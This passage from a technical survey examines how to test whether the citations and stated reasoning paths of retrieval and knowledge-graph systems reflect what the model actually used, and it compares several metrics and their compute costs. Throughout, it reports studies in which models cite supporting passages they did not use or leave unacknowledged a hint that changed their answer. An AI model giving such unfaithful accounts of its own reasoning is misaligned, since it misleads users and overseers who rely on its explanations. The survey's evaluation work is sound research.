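These rates depend on the details of the test. Moving a date by two to five years lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate to 4.6%, and moving it by 120 to 200 years raised it to 16.3%. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so Abbas and colleagues describe their measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. Showing the model four worked examples instead of none also raised the rate, from 5.4% to 12.6%.

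An earlier version of the test left the passage titles unchanged. The model could then read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and the test wrongly classified the claim as coming from memory. Correcting this lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Abbas and colleagues suggest that similar leaks help explain why Wallat and colleagues' rates were so much higher. This seems unlikely, because Wallat and colleagues added text without replacing any facts. The two tests also measure different things, since one tracks the citation and the other tracks the answer.

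The study also found that entailment models did no better than chance at picking out the claims from memory, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.55 for the main one. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the question-answering model selecting a citation that agrees with its answer from memory. That may happen in ordinary use, but it can't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the true value from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passages contained the stated value for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the cited claims from the passages, so searching the cited passage for the date would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The result instead reflects the entailment models' failure to detect a contradiction. In ordinary use the passages would contain the right date, so neither an entailment model nor a search for the date would help.

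A model may also know an answer without using that knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages on 191 of those claims. Assuming that the model answers from memory whenever it can would therefore usually be wrong, at least when the passages contradict what it knows.

### Rewarding citations directly

If rewarding correct answers doesn't improve citations, developers could reward the citations themselves, but many such rewards measure support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, bases 60% of its citation reward on citation quality and 40% on format. Its judge assesses quality by checking whether the cited text supports the statement. Like the VERITAS reward for supported reasoning, this would reward citing a supporting passage that the model never used.

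*SelfCite* (2025) comes closer to rewarding use. It adds a necessity score for the cited sentences to a sufficiency score. With *p(·)* as the model's score for its original statement,

reward = [p(all) − p(without cited)] + [p(only cited) − p(all)] = p(only cited) − p(without cited).

This is the same as Fid+ minus Fid−, so it has the same problem with backup routes. Abbas and colleagues tested their own versions of both scores on claims with known labels. The average AUROC was 0.59 for necessity and 0.67 for sufficiency, so the scores identified the source of a claim better than chance but not reliably.

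Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planted-text test during training and penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. Scoring would take little compute and wouldn't need a judge. But a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray fragments, or by checking support more carefully after answering from memory. The training would probably make citations more accurate, which is useful, but not necessarily more faithful.

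### Presentation and a more recent model

Command R+ and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, so their rates may not apply to current systems. Selvam and Ghosh's more recent study of GPT-5.4 also found that citations depend on how documents are presented. The model answered everyday questions by searching the web, and the researchers then picked 113 pairs in which both documents supported the same fact. They rewrote one document in each pair, once as plain prose and once with headings and lists, and had the model write its answer again with everything else unchanged.

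The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer than the prose version, with no increase in the total number of citations. The document's chance of being cited at all rose by 4.5 points, but this was not statistically significant. The two versions also differed somewhat in wording. When the researchers kept the wording identical and only put each sentence on its own line in a list, the effect was positive across all the pairs but negative in a repeated subset.

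The study also shows that an experiment can measure the effect of search rank better than a simple comparison of citation rates. GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of documents that first appeared at the top of the search results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. Placing a document above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by only 7.9 percentage points in one set of pairs and had no effect in a second set. Most of the original gap probably reflects better documents ranking higher.

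Selvam and Ghosh measured which documents received credit, not which ones the model used. Even so, their results make it risky to judge how much a document contributed by how often it is cited.

### Adapting the test to graph paths

Two experiments come close to a planted-text test for graphs. In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) tested agents that explore a knowledge graph and cite the entities behind their answers. On 25 questions that the language model could not answer alone, removing the cited entities lowered the standard agent's accuracy from 76% to 36%. Removing the same number of random entities did not lower it. The citations therefore pointed to evidence that mattered, although each question changes accuracy by 4 percentage points and the agent searched the graph afresh each time.

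One version of the agent had to submit its evidence before it could answer, which should make post-rationalization harder. When it had access only to the entities it had cited, its accuracy fell from 80% to 28%. Evidently, requiring citations first didn't make them a complete record of what the agent used. But some of the drop may have occurred because removing everything else also removed the connections the agent needed to move through the graph.

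Canedo asked models to quote the triples they had used, then measured the share of quoted triples that appeared in the supplied subgraph. When he surrounded the relevant triples with unrelated ones, this evidence score fell from 0.914 to 0.888, although the answers stayed about as good. He takes this to mean that the models cited irrelevant triples more often. But quoting an irrelevant triple from the prompt should not lower the score, because that triple is in the supplied subgraph. The models may instead have quoted more triples that were not in the prompt.

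Neither experiment planted a misleading triple and checked whether the explanation moved to it. The following adaptation is therefore a proposal:

1. Give each triple in the prompt a random code, and ask the model to cite a code for each step of its stated path. Random codes stay the same when the evaluator adds a triple, whereas numbers might shift.
2. Add a decoy triple that repeats the words of one step but concerns different entities. For "Nolan was born in London", it could be (Born in London, produced by, Nolan Pictures), about an invented film and company.
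3. Ask again and check whether the birthplace step now cites the decoy.
4. Repeat the test with a neutral triple in the same position, such as (Made in Rome, produced by, Alpine Pictures), and subtract the rate at which the model cites it for that step.

The test's design doesn't force the control to be 0, because it adds a new triple instead of extending one the model had already passed over. The evaluator should also vary the decoy's position.

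The decoy must not create another route to the answer. The triple (Nolan, filmed in, London) would be a poor choice because it connects Nolan to London and so to the United Kingdom. A model could follow that route, and citing the decoy would then be faithful even though the reasoning would be bad.

A moved citation would not show where the answer came from, so the evaluator should also change Nolan's birthplace and check whether the answer changes, as Abbas and colleagues did with dates. The new birthplace has to replace the old one everywhere in the prompt, including entity descriptions and alternative names, or the old one will leak through as it did in the unedited titles. If the answer matches the new birthplace but the citation follows the decoy, the model is probably reading the graph but citing it incorrectly. If the answer stays the same and the citation never moves, the model may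 be answering from memory, or from Nolan's citizenship, and choosing plausible evidence afterwards.

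## What the tests cost and what cheaper substitutes offer

Rerunning the model accounts for most of the computation in an intervention. On graphs of ordinary size, computing the distance between two answers takes almost no time, so speeding it up saves very little. Larger savings come from running the model fewer times or replacing some runs with scores that take less computation.

### Where the cost goes

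If an evaluator tests *N* altered graphs and runs each prompt *r* times, the cost for one question is roughly

cost = retrieval + r(1 + N) × (generation + embedding + distance).

The 1 is for the original graph. Retrieval appears once because the evaluator edits the logged subgraph. A search agent retrieves again in every run, so its retrieval term belongs inside the brackets. Generation is usually the largest part, since the model reads each altered prompt and then writes its answer one token at a time. Embedding a short answer takes a single pass through a much smaller model.

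Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, measured computation in forward passes, or single runs of an input through the model. Their necessity and sufficiency scores took five passes each, one for each share of the text they removed or kept (1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%). Two other metrics took one pass per token, an average of 87 over three datasets and 193 on film reviews. The models were small text classifiers, which give a full prediction in one pass, but the pattern also applies to graphs. Testing a stated path as a group takes the same number of passes however large the subgraph is, while testing every component separately takes more as the subgraph grows.

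### Distance computations

The table shows how the work grows with *n*, the number of items on each side. The counts leave out constant factors, so they are only a rough guide.

| Computation | Growth | 40 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine for every pair of items | n² | 1,600 | 40,000 |
| One-sided transport to the nearest item | n² | 1,600 | 40,000 |
| Exact Wasserstein distance | n³ log n | 240,000 | 42 million |
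| Sinkhorn approximation, per round | n² | 1,600 | 40,000 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, direct sum | n⁴ | 2.6 million | 1.6 billion |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, squared differences | n³ | 64,000 | 8 million |
| Exact graph edit distance | Exponential in the worst case | Often impractical | Usually impractical |

Kusner and colleagues and Togninalli and colleagues both report that the running time of exact transport grows as n³ log n. The Sinkhorn method approximates it by adding a small penalty that favors spread-out transport plans, then rescaling the plan's rows and columns in turn until the weights on both sides match. A smaller penalty brings the result closer to the exact distance but requires more rounds of rescaling. Togninalli and colleagues suggest approximations of this kind for graphs with thousands of nodes. A retrieved subgraph of 40 or even 200 triples rarely needs an approximation.

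Gromov-Wasserstein compares every pair of nodes in one graph with every pair in the other, so for graphs of n nodes, the full sum has n⁴ terms. Vayer and colleagues use a shortcut for squared differences that reduces each evaluation to about n³ steps. A solver must evaluate the sum many times and can still stop at a plan that isn't the best.

Graph edit distance is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every graph. Two 40-node graphs have about 8 × 10⁴⁷ one-to-one matchings, compared with 24 for two four-node paths. But the matching is already known if both graphs use the same identifiers, as they usually do when an evaluator compares a subgraph with an altered copy of itself. The distance is then just a count of the differences.

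### A budget for 40 nodes

Suppose the retrieved subgraph has 40 nodes. To test the removal of each node in turn, the system must answer the question 41 times, including once with the original graph. Testing the removal of every pair adds 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 answers. Fitting a surrogate to 20 altered graphs takes 21 answers, again including the original. The table compares these methods with a short test of the stated path, which has five conditions: the original graph, the graph without the path, the path alone, the graph without some irrelevant triples, and no graph.

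| Test | Answers per question | 1,000 questions | With five runs of each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five conditions for the stated path | 5 | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Surrogate, 20 altered graphs | 21 | 21,000 | 105,000 |
| Every single removal | 41 | 41,000 | 205,000 |
| Surrogate, 100 altered graphs and 50 held out | 151 | 151,000 | 755,000 |
| Every single and paired removal | 821 | 821,000 | 4,105,000 |

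The surrogate with 20 altered graphs takes less computation, but 20 samples are too few for 40 nodes, so the version with 151 answers is a fairer comparison.

Counting nodes can also understate the work. If the same subgraph has 200 triples and the evaluator removes triples instead of nodes, removing each triple individually requires 201 answers, and removing every pair requires another 19,900.

An evaluator who only wants to test the stated path needs just the pairs that include at least one of its nodes. If the path has four nodes, that is 150 of the 780 pairs. A program can reduce the number of tests further by searching the subgraph for other routes to the answer and removing those routes together with the path. In the *Inception* subgraph, testing the birthplace and citizenship triples jointly takes one extra answer, while testing all pairs of the five triples would take ten.

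### KG-SMILE's running times

Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues timed KG-SMILE with 20 altered graphs on Google Colab's standard service.

| Score for comparing answers | Bayesian ridge regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 25.01 s | 25.60 s |
| Wasserstein | 27.02 s | 25.68 s |
| Inverse Wasserstein | 20.02 s | 25.20 s |
| Inverse Wasserstein and cosine | 23.32 s | 23.43 s |
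| Wasserstein and cosine | 18.18 s | 17.17 s |

The paper presents the table as a trade-off between speed and explanation quality, but the differences in time are unlikely to come from the scores. The fastest option computes both Wasserstein and cosine, so it should take at least as long as either one alone, yet with linear regression it was about eight seconds faster than each. Inverse Wasserstein is also seven seconds faster than ordinary Wasserstein in one column, although it starts from the same distance. Differences in generation time or network delay are a much better explanation, and the paper doesn't report repeated timings that could rule them out.

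The text also reports that inverse Wasserstein took 27.02 seconds because it requires more computation, but the table lists that time for ordinary Wasserstein and 20.02 seconds for inverse Wasserstein.

The times still give a rough idea of how long the whole procedure takes: 0.9 to 1.4 seconds per altered graph, or about 5 to 8 hours for 1,000 questions run one after another. At the same speed, all single and paired removals with five runs each would take 41 to 64 days. Running the calls in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the number of calls.

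### What XGRAG and KGRAG-Ex count

Li and colleagues estimate the cost of one XGRAG explanation as

C ≈ N × C_invoke,

where *N* is the number of nodes or edges to remove and *C_invoke* is the cost of calling the underlying graph system once. They chose LightRAG as that system because an earlier one, GraphRAG, costs far more per query. Their figures come from the LightRAG paper, which used a legal dataset. One GraphRAG retrieval took about 610,000 tokens and hundreds of calls, while LightRAG took one call and fewer than 100 tokens. For 40 nodes, the formula gives 24.4 million tokens with GraphRAG and under 4,000 with LightRAG.

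These figures cover only retrieval, which XGRAG does once. It then repeatedly alters the retrieved subgraph and reruns the generator, which has to read the altered subgraph and write an answer each time. If the subgraph takes up 1,000 tokens of the prompt, the model reads 41,000 tokens to produce 41 answers, whichever system retrieved it. Adding retrieval would bring the total to about 651,000 tokens with GraphRAG and 41,000 with LightRAG. GraphRAG would therefore use about 16 times as many tokens as LightRAG, rather than 6,000 times as many.

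Balanos and colleagues compared KGRAG-Ex with RAG-Ex, which they set to remove five tokens of text at a time. KGRAG-Ex made 20 calls per question instead of 65 on MMLU, and 19 instead of 61 on MedMCQA. Token use fell by a smaller proportion, from 4,032 to 2,112 on MMLU and from 3,661 to about 2,181 on MedMCQA, because each call used more tokens. A path of seven nodes would need 20 calls, one for the original run and one to remove each of the seven nodes, six edges and six triples.

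The saving may come as much from how RAG-Ex moved through the text as from the graph. Judging by its token count, RAG-Ex seems to have moved its five-token window one token at a time, so neighboring removals shared four of their five tokens. A 68-token text has 64 such windows, each leaving 63 tokens, for a total of 64 × 63 = 4,032. Non-overlapping blocks of five tokens don't fit the figures, since 64 blocks would mean a text of about 320 tokens and a far larger total. But on a 68-token text, non-overlapping blocks would have needed only about 15 calls, fewer than KGRAG-Ex needed.

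### Sampling the removals

Leave-one-out removes each source in turn. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) replace it with a small number of runs in which each source (usually a sentence) has a 50% chance of removal. They then fit a linear surrogate with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to 0, because they found that only a few sources usually matter to any one statement. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

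The runs also take less compute than generating an ordinary answer, because the model only calculates how probable its original statement is given the remaining sources, in one forward pass. This avoids the random variation from sampling new answers, but it requires access to token probabilities.

The researchers tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, ContextCite consistently matched or beat leave-one-out, averaged attention, gradients and embedding similarity. One measure was how well its scores predicted the effects of new random removals, the kind of held-out check that KG-SMILE lacked. In another experiment, the researchers planted malicious instructions that changed the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence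 that it can find a single strong cause.

Backup routes are harder to handle. Random removal can reveal them, since Nolan's birthplace and citizenship would both be missing in about 8 of 32 runs. But a linear surrogate fits them poorly, and with so few runs one route could easily get more weight than the other by chance. Removing half the graph also produces inputs quite unlike the original.

For a subgraph of 40 nodes, doing 32 runs instead of 41 saves little. The method becomes much more attractive with 200 triples, or when the alternative is testing hundreds of pairs.

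*AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out instead, by combining three shortcuts:

- **Caching.** The model stores its intermediate results for the text before the removed part and reuses them. If 40 triples have equal length, this halves the amount of triple text that the model has to process across all 40 removals.
- **Hierarchical attribution.** The evaluator removes large groups, then tests individual items only in the groups that mattered. With eight groups of five, opening two groups would take 18 removals instead of 40.
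- **Proxy modeling.** A smaller model stands in for the one that wrote the answer.

Caching is safe because it doesn't change the result. The other two need more care when measuring explanation fidelity. If the birthplace and citizenship triples are in different groups, removing either group may change nothing, so the evaluator would never test the triples in them individually. A smaller model may also have less information about Nolan in its parameters. It could then depend on a triple that the original model never needed, and an answer that the original produced from its parameters would look like one taken from the graph.

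### Learning from attention

A language model has many attention heads, each of which assigns its own weights to the earlier text. A common method averages these weights over all the heads to estimate which text the model used. This takes little extra computation because the model already computes the weights while it answers. In the ContextCite tests, the average did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so success on one model doesn't guarantee success on another.

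Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, show why averaging can fail. They asked Phi-3.5-mini for a football kicker's shortest field goal. One head focused on the three distances that the answer mentioned, while two others focused on apparently unrelated parts of the passage. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each head by predicting the effects of random removals:

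score of a source = sum over heads of (coefficient × attention to the source).

Training AT2 used 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which required about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a new answer took less than half the time of one forward pass. AT2 did about as well as separate surrogates fitted with many removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention was again poor. Coefficients trained on general instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself.

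For a small evaluation, training AT2 may take more compute than it saves. Running ContextCite on 1,000 answers takes 32,000 passes, half the compute needed to train AT2. The two methods require equal compute at 2,000 answers, unless someone has already trained coefficients for the same model.

AT2 needs access to the model's internals, and its tests used text passages and written reasoning rather than lists of triples. An evaluator who applies it to a graph should check a sample of its scores against the effects of actually removing triples. AT2 can also estimate which parts of a model's written reasoning influenced its final answer, so it could help find steps in a rationale's stated path that had no effect.

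### Path Reliance Degree and Semantic Alignment Score

Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, designed two internal scores specifically for graphs. Path Reliance Degree (PRD) measures how much attention the model gives to the shortest path between the entities in the question and those in the correct answer. Let *a*(path) be the share of a head's attention on tokens in that path, and *a*(other) the share on all other tokens. Then

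PRD = average of [a(path) − a(other)],

taken over every layer, head and answer token. It runs from −1 to 1. Because the two shares add up to 1, the median PRD of 0.727 in the experiment means that about 86% of the attention went to the path.

Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) compares the model's internal state at each answer token, *hₜ*, with vectors *gᵢ* for the triples on the path and a selection of nearby triples. It takes the best match for each token and averages over the *T* tokens:

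SAS = (1/T) Σₜ maxᵢ cos(hₜ, gᵢ).

The same language model produces both kinds of vector. A higher score is supposed to mean that the answer draws more on the retrieved knowledge.

The researchers tested Llama-2-7B on 5,000 film questions from MetaQA that each need only one triple to answer. Each prompt had up to about 20 triples and always included the shortest path. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it didn't match the reference answer closely enough. Hallucinated answers had lower SAS, by 0.60 standard deviations, and slightly higher PRD, by 0.18 standard deviations.

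High PRD has been interpreted as a sign of over-reliance on a shortcut, but its association with hallucination depended on SAS. Among answers with high SAS, 9.5% of those with high PRD were hallucinated, compared with 5.0% with low PRD. Among answers with low SAS, the order reversed, with 10.9% for high PRD and 22.2% for low PRD. It would also be strange to describe the model's attention to the shortest path as a shortcut here, since on a one-step question that path is the evidence.

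A detector built from the scores had these AUCs:

| Features | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PRD | 0.550 | 0.507 |
| SAS | 0.632 | 0.633 |
| PRD and SAS | 0.657 | 0.673 |
| PRD, SAS and surface features | 0.833 | 0.851 |

The surface features included the answer's length, word repetition and number of commas. Adding them improved the detector far more than combining PRD with SAS did. The paper calls PRD and SAS the foundation of the detector, but it doesn't report results for the surface features alone, so these internal scores may add very little to the final result.

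Both scores depend on the shortest path to the correct answer, so an evaluator has to know that answer in advance, even though the paper says the detector needs no labeled answers. For a live system, the evaluator could use the model's own answer instead, but the reported AUCs would not apply.

To measure explanation fidelity, it makes more sense to replace the shortest path with the stated path and compare it with control triples of similar length. High attention to the stated path would then count for the explanation instead of against it. The labels would also need to record whether the model used the path rather than whether its answer was correct.

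Even then, attention and alignment would be evidence of use but not proof. A head can attend to the birthplace triple without affecting the answer. By the later layers, the tokens of one triple also carry information from earlier parts of the prompt, so attention to London may partly be attention to that information. Alignment can mislead because a model that remembers Nolan's country may have an internal state resembling any triple that contains "United Kingdom", whether or not it read that triple. Blocking all attention to a triple and measuring the change in the answer's probability can help to settle whether the model used it. AT2 removes sources this way when it learns its coefficients.

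Zhai, Zubiaga and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful Knowledge Graph Explanation Through Deep Alignment in Commonsense Question Answering*, proposed an earlier score, LM-KG Fidelity, for systems that process the graph with a separate encoder and combine the result with a language model. They found that the encoder's output can diverge from the final prediction, and when it does, an explanation taken from the encoder may be spurious. LM-KG Fidelity assesses how reliable the graph representation is, and their training method brings the encoder and language model into closer agreement. This work is useful for older designs and for newer ones that still use an encoder, but systems that put the triples in the prompt as plain text have no separate encoder to compare.

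### Choosing a test for the budget

| Extra work per question | Suitable test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No model calls | Path precision and the connection check | Can't detect an unused path |
| Less than one forward pass, after training | AT2 scores | Needs model internals and checking against removals |
| 4 answers | Path removed, path alone, control removal, no graph | Backup routes can hide use |
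| 32 forward passes | ContextCite | Needs probabilities and describes backup routes poorly |
| 40 answers | Every single removal | Misses backup routes |
| 150 answers | Surrogate with held-out graphs | Represents joint effects only roughly |
| 820 answers | Every single and paired removal | Misses effects that need three or more removals |

For most evaluations, the four extra answers are the best place to start, with repeated runs if the output varies. After that, one call that removes the path and its obvious alternatives together is usually a better next step than removing 40 nodes separately.

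A quick screen followed by interventions on a sample is enough to estimate how often a system's explanations are unfaithful, or to compare systems that differ by a wide margin. The sample has to include explanations that passed the screen, because a path with full support will pass even if the system didn't use it. Testing only the failures would miss these cases, which interventions are meant to detect.

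Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations pass the support check and 100 fail. The evaluator picks 100 at random from each group and runs the five conditions five times each, for a total of 5,000 answers instead of 25,000. If 30 of the explanations that passed and 70 of those that failed show no sign of use, the estimate for the whole set is

0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 34%,

with a margin of about 8 percentage points. Simply pooling the sample would give 50%, because it contains far too many failures. If the two groups had turned out to have similar rates, the screen would not be worth keeping.

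Sampling doesn't help someone who has to rely on one particular explanation, such as a doctor checking a recommendation. But testing one answer thoroughly is practical. At KG-SMILE's speed, all 821 answers for a 40-node subgraph would take 12 to 18 minutes.

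## Testing the metric before relying on it

A fidelity metric's scores alone don't show whether the metric works. To test it, an evaluator needs cases where they already know the model's true reason. Substitutes for such cases are unreliable. XGRAG's reference list depends on similarity to the answer, and KG-SMILE's test depends on accuracy, so neither shows what the model used. Agreement with the retrieved evidence doesn't show this either, as *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) also points out.

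### Diagnosticity and chance

Diagnosticity is how often a metric gives a faithful explanation a higher score than an unfaithful one. Chan and colleagues introduced the measure. Let *Z* be a set of pairs, each with a faithful explanation *u* and an unfaithful explanation *v* of the same answer. For a metric *F*,

D(F) = (number of pairs with F(u) > F(v)) / |Z|.

Suppose a metric scores 100 pairs of explanations. The faithful explanation scores higher in 60 pairs, lower in 25 and the same in 15, so diagnosticity is 0.60.

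Random scores that never tie would give a diagnosticity of 0.5. But the formula counts ties as failures, so the chance level is lower for a metric that often ties. If a metric labels each explanation faithful or unfaithful by tossing a coin, half the pairs tie and its diagnosticity is 0.25. Giving half credit for ties brings the chance level back to 0.5 for any random metric, and raises the score in the example to 0.675.

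Chan and colleagues used random importance scores as the unfaithful explanations and the output of methods such as LIME as the faithful ones. Their necessity and sufficiency scores had average diagnosticities of 74% to 77%. A yes-or-no metric, which checked whether removing the most important word changed the prediction, had diagnosticities of 8% to 10%. Removing one word rarely changes a prediction, so this metric gave both explanations the same score in most pairs.

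In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) used the same kind of pairs but got only 0.394 for necessity and 0.349 for sufficiency. Their versions of the scores treat any rise in probability as no change, which creates more ties and may explain part of the conflict. They also used some different datasets and explanation methods. When they masked part of every word's vector instead of deleting whole words, the scores rose to 0.529 and 0.462.

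The model's true reason was unknown in both studies. Both relied on the assumption that an established method is more faithful than random numbers, which is reasonable but makes the test easy. A metric could pass and still be unable to distinguish between two sensible explanations.

### Changing the reason but not the answer

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) made a harder test. They edited a model's knowledge to create two versions that should give the same answer for different reasons. Each version has an explanation that fits it but is unfaithful to the other. Both explanations are fluent and relevant, and the metric scores them on the same version of the model.

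They used four tasks:

- **Fact checking.** The question is "Is Rihanna a singer?" One version of the model is told that she is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer, so both should answer "No".
- **Analogy.** The model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". One version has the real capitals. The other has some false ones, so it should rely on Paris being a city in France.
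- **Object counting.** The model counts the fruits among a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit. The answer is two, and it is still two if an edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape furniture.
- **Multi-hop reasoning.** One of the 200 questions asks whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. The two versions give Khan seven or eleven children, both more than Caesar's three.

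The researchers tested seven metrics. Counterfactual Edits inserts a random word into the question and counts an explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the word. Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps a second model predict the answer. Early Answering cuts the explanation short, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, and Adding Mistakes puts an error in it. For these three, a larger change in the answer's probability means a higher faithfulness score. Paraphrasing rewords the explanation, and a larger change means a lower score. CC-SHAP compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation.

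The table shows each metric's diagnosticity for Qwen2.5-7B and then Gemma-2-9B. CC-SHAP appears twice because it works for explanations written before or after the answer.

| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, after | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
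| Counterfactual Edits | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Early Answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
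| CC-SHAP, before | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that all the metrics often fail to beat a random baseline. Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric, scoring above 0.5 in all eight tests, but the difference was statistically significant in only five. Filler Tokens scored 0.824 on one model and 0.280 on the other for the same task, so a good result on one model is weak evidence that a metric will work on another.

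The multi-hop task is the closest to checking a stated path, and no metric scored significantly above chance (0.5) on it. But with 200 questions, a score must reach about 0.57 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a metric that is slightly better than chance. Paraphrasing did, however, reach 0.615 on this task with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Larger models didn't help consistently, since paraphrasing's score on the analogy task fell from 0.711 at 7 billion parameters to 0.396 at 72 billion.

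Continuous scores did better than yes-or-no versions of the same metrics in every comparison. On fact checking with Qwen, Early Answering scored 0.030 as a yes-or-no metric and 0.752 as a continuous one. Much of this gain probably comes from breaking ties. The best yes-or-no version scored 0.278, so assigning scores at random would have done better than any of them. Continuous scores are still more useful for ranking explanations, but a fair comparison would report wins, losses and ties separately.

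### Whether the edits fixed the true reason

The main experiments edited each model by adding the new fact to the prompt and telling the model to use it. This is close to how RAG works, so the results are relevant to retrieval. But the instruction didn't guarantee that the model used the fact.

On fact checking, a "No" answer is evidence that the edit had an effect, because an unedited model should say that Rihanna is a singer. The answer doesn't provide this evidence on the other three tasks, where the edited and unedited models should give the same answer. A model that did not use the new number of children and relied on stored information that Khan had many would still answer correctly, but the "faithful" explanation would then be false.

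Zaman and Srivastava used synthetic explanations, written to mention the edited fact, because a model's own explanation may leave it out. When they let Qwen write its own explanations, it often left out the edit on the analogy and object-counting tasks. However, a synthetic explanation is faithful only if the edit worked.

To check the edits, they measured how surprising each explanation was to the edited model, expecting the faithful explanation in each pair to be less surprising. It was in nearly all pairs on fact checking but in fewer than half on the analogy task, so the analogy scores, including CC-SHAP's 0.939, are hard to interpret. The check is also lenient, because repeating a fact from the prompt makes an explanation less surprising whether or not the fact influenced the answer.

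They also tried MEMIT, which edits the model's weights instead of its prompt. Scores from the two methods correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 across metrics, which they take as strong agreement. But two metrics scored close to 0 under both methods, and these produce most of the correlation. Without them, the correlation for fact checking falls from 0.91 to about −0.37. Filler Tokens, the best metric on that task with prompt edits, scored 0.824 with those edits but 0.459 with MEMIT.

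### Where recent comparisons agree and conflict

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared metrics with human labels from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of reasoning by four language models. One metric removes each reasoning step in turn and measures the change in the answer's probability. Its AUROC was 0.349, so it tended to score unfaithful reasoning higher than faithful reasoning. A GPT-4o-mini judge reached 0.782. Treating an explanation as unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong gave 0.696, because 69% of the explanations labeled unfaithful came with wrong answers.

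The researchers suggest that removing a step changes little when a model has really solved a problem, because the model can work out the missing step again. Backup routes in graphs cause the same difficulty. However, the human labels don't establish the model's actual reasons, and the annotators may have judged an explanation more harshly when its answer was wrong.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, got much better results from an intervention. They gave Qwen3-4B lists of facts about invented entities and asked questions that took two to six lookups. They then changed a step in the model's written reasoning to name a different entity. In 88.2% of cases, the model gave exactly the answer that followed from the changed step and the facts in the prompt.

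They also left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activations at the stated step with those from a run that named the other entity. This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activations in a random place. They conclude that editing text overstates faithfulness, since the model may just be rereading the altered text. Part of the gap could also come from the limits of replacing activations, which worked only 83% of the time when applied to the original fact in the prompt.

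The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one deletes steps and the other replaces them. Replacement is easier to interpret because the model can reconstruct a deleted step, whereas substituting a specific alternative should lead to a specific new answer.

Abbas and colleagues also used replacement to establish where claims came from, then scored ten attribution methods on the same claims. The best methods compared the model's predictions at the disputed value with and without the passages, and had an average AUROC of 0.79. Measuring the effect of removing one passage at a time averaged about 0.61. ContextCite scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, no better than chance, although it had predicted the effects of removals well in its own tests. Predicting the effect of removing a passage is a different task from identifying where a claim came from. Even the best signal mostly measured what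 the model already knew, and its AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 0.651 on claims that the model could produce without any passages.

Faithfulness scores also depend heavily on how faithfulness is defined. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) examined 10,276 cases in which a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer, and counted the reasoning as faithful if it acknowledged the hint. A keyword search rated 74.4% of cases as faithful, the same search backed by a panel of language models rated 82.6%, and a Claude Sonnet 4 judge rated 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models by the panel's ratings and seventh by Claude's. The panel often accepted a mention of the hint, while Claude looked for signs that the answer depended on the hint.

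Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, found that two metrics disagreed roughly half the time about whether an explanation was faithful. This is partly because they counted only the top quarter of scores on one metric as faithful, whatever those scores were. If the other metric had labeled half the explanations faithful, the two would have disagreed half the time by chance alone.

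### Known-reason tests for retrieval

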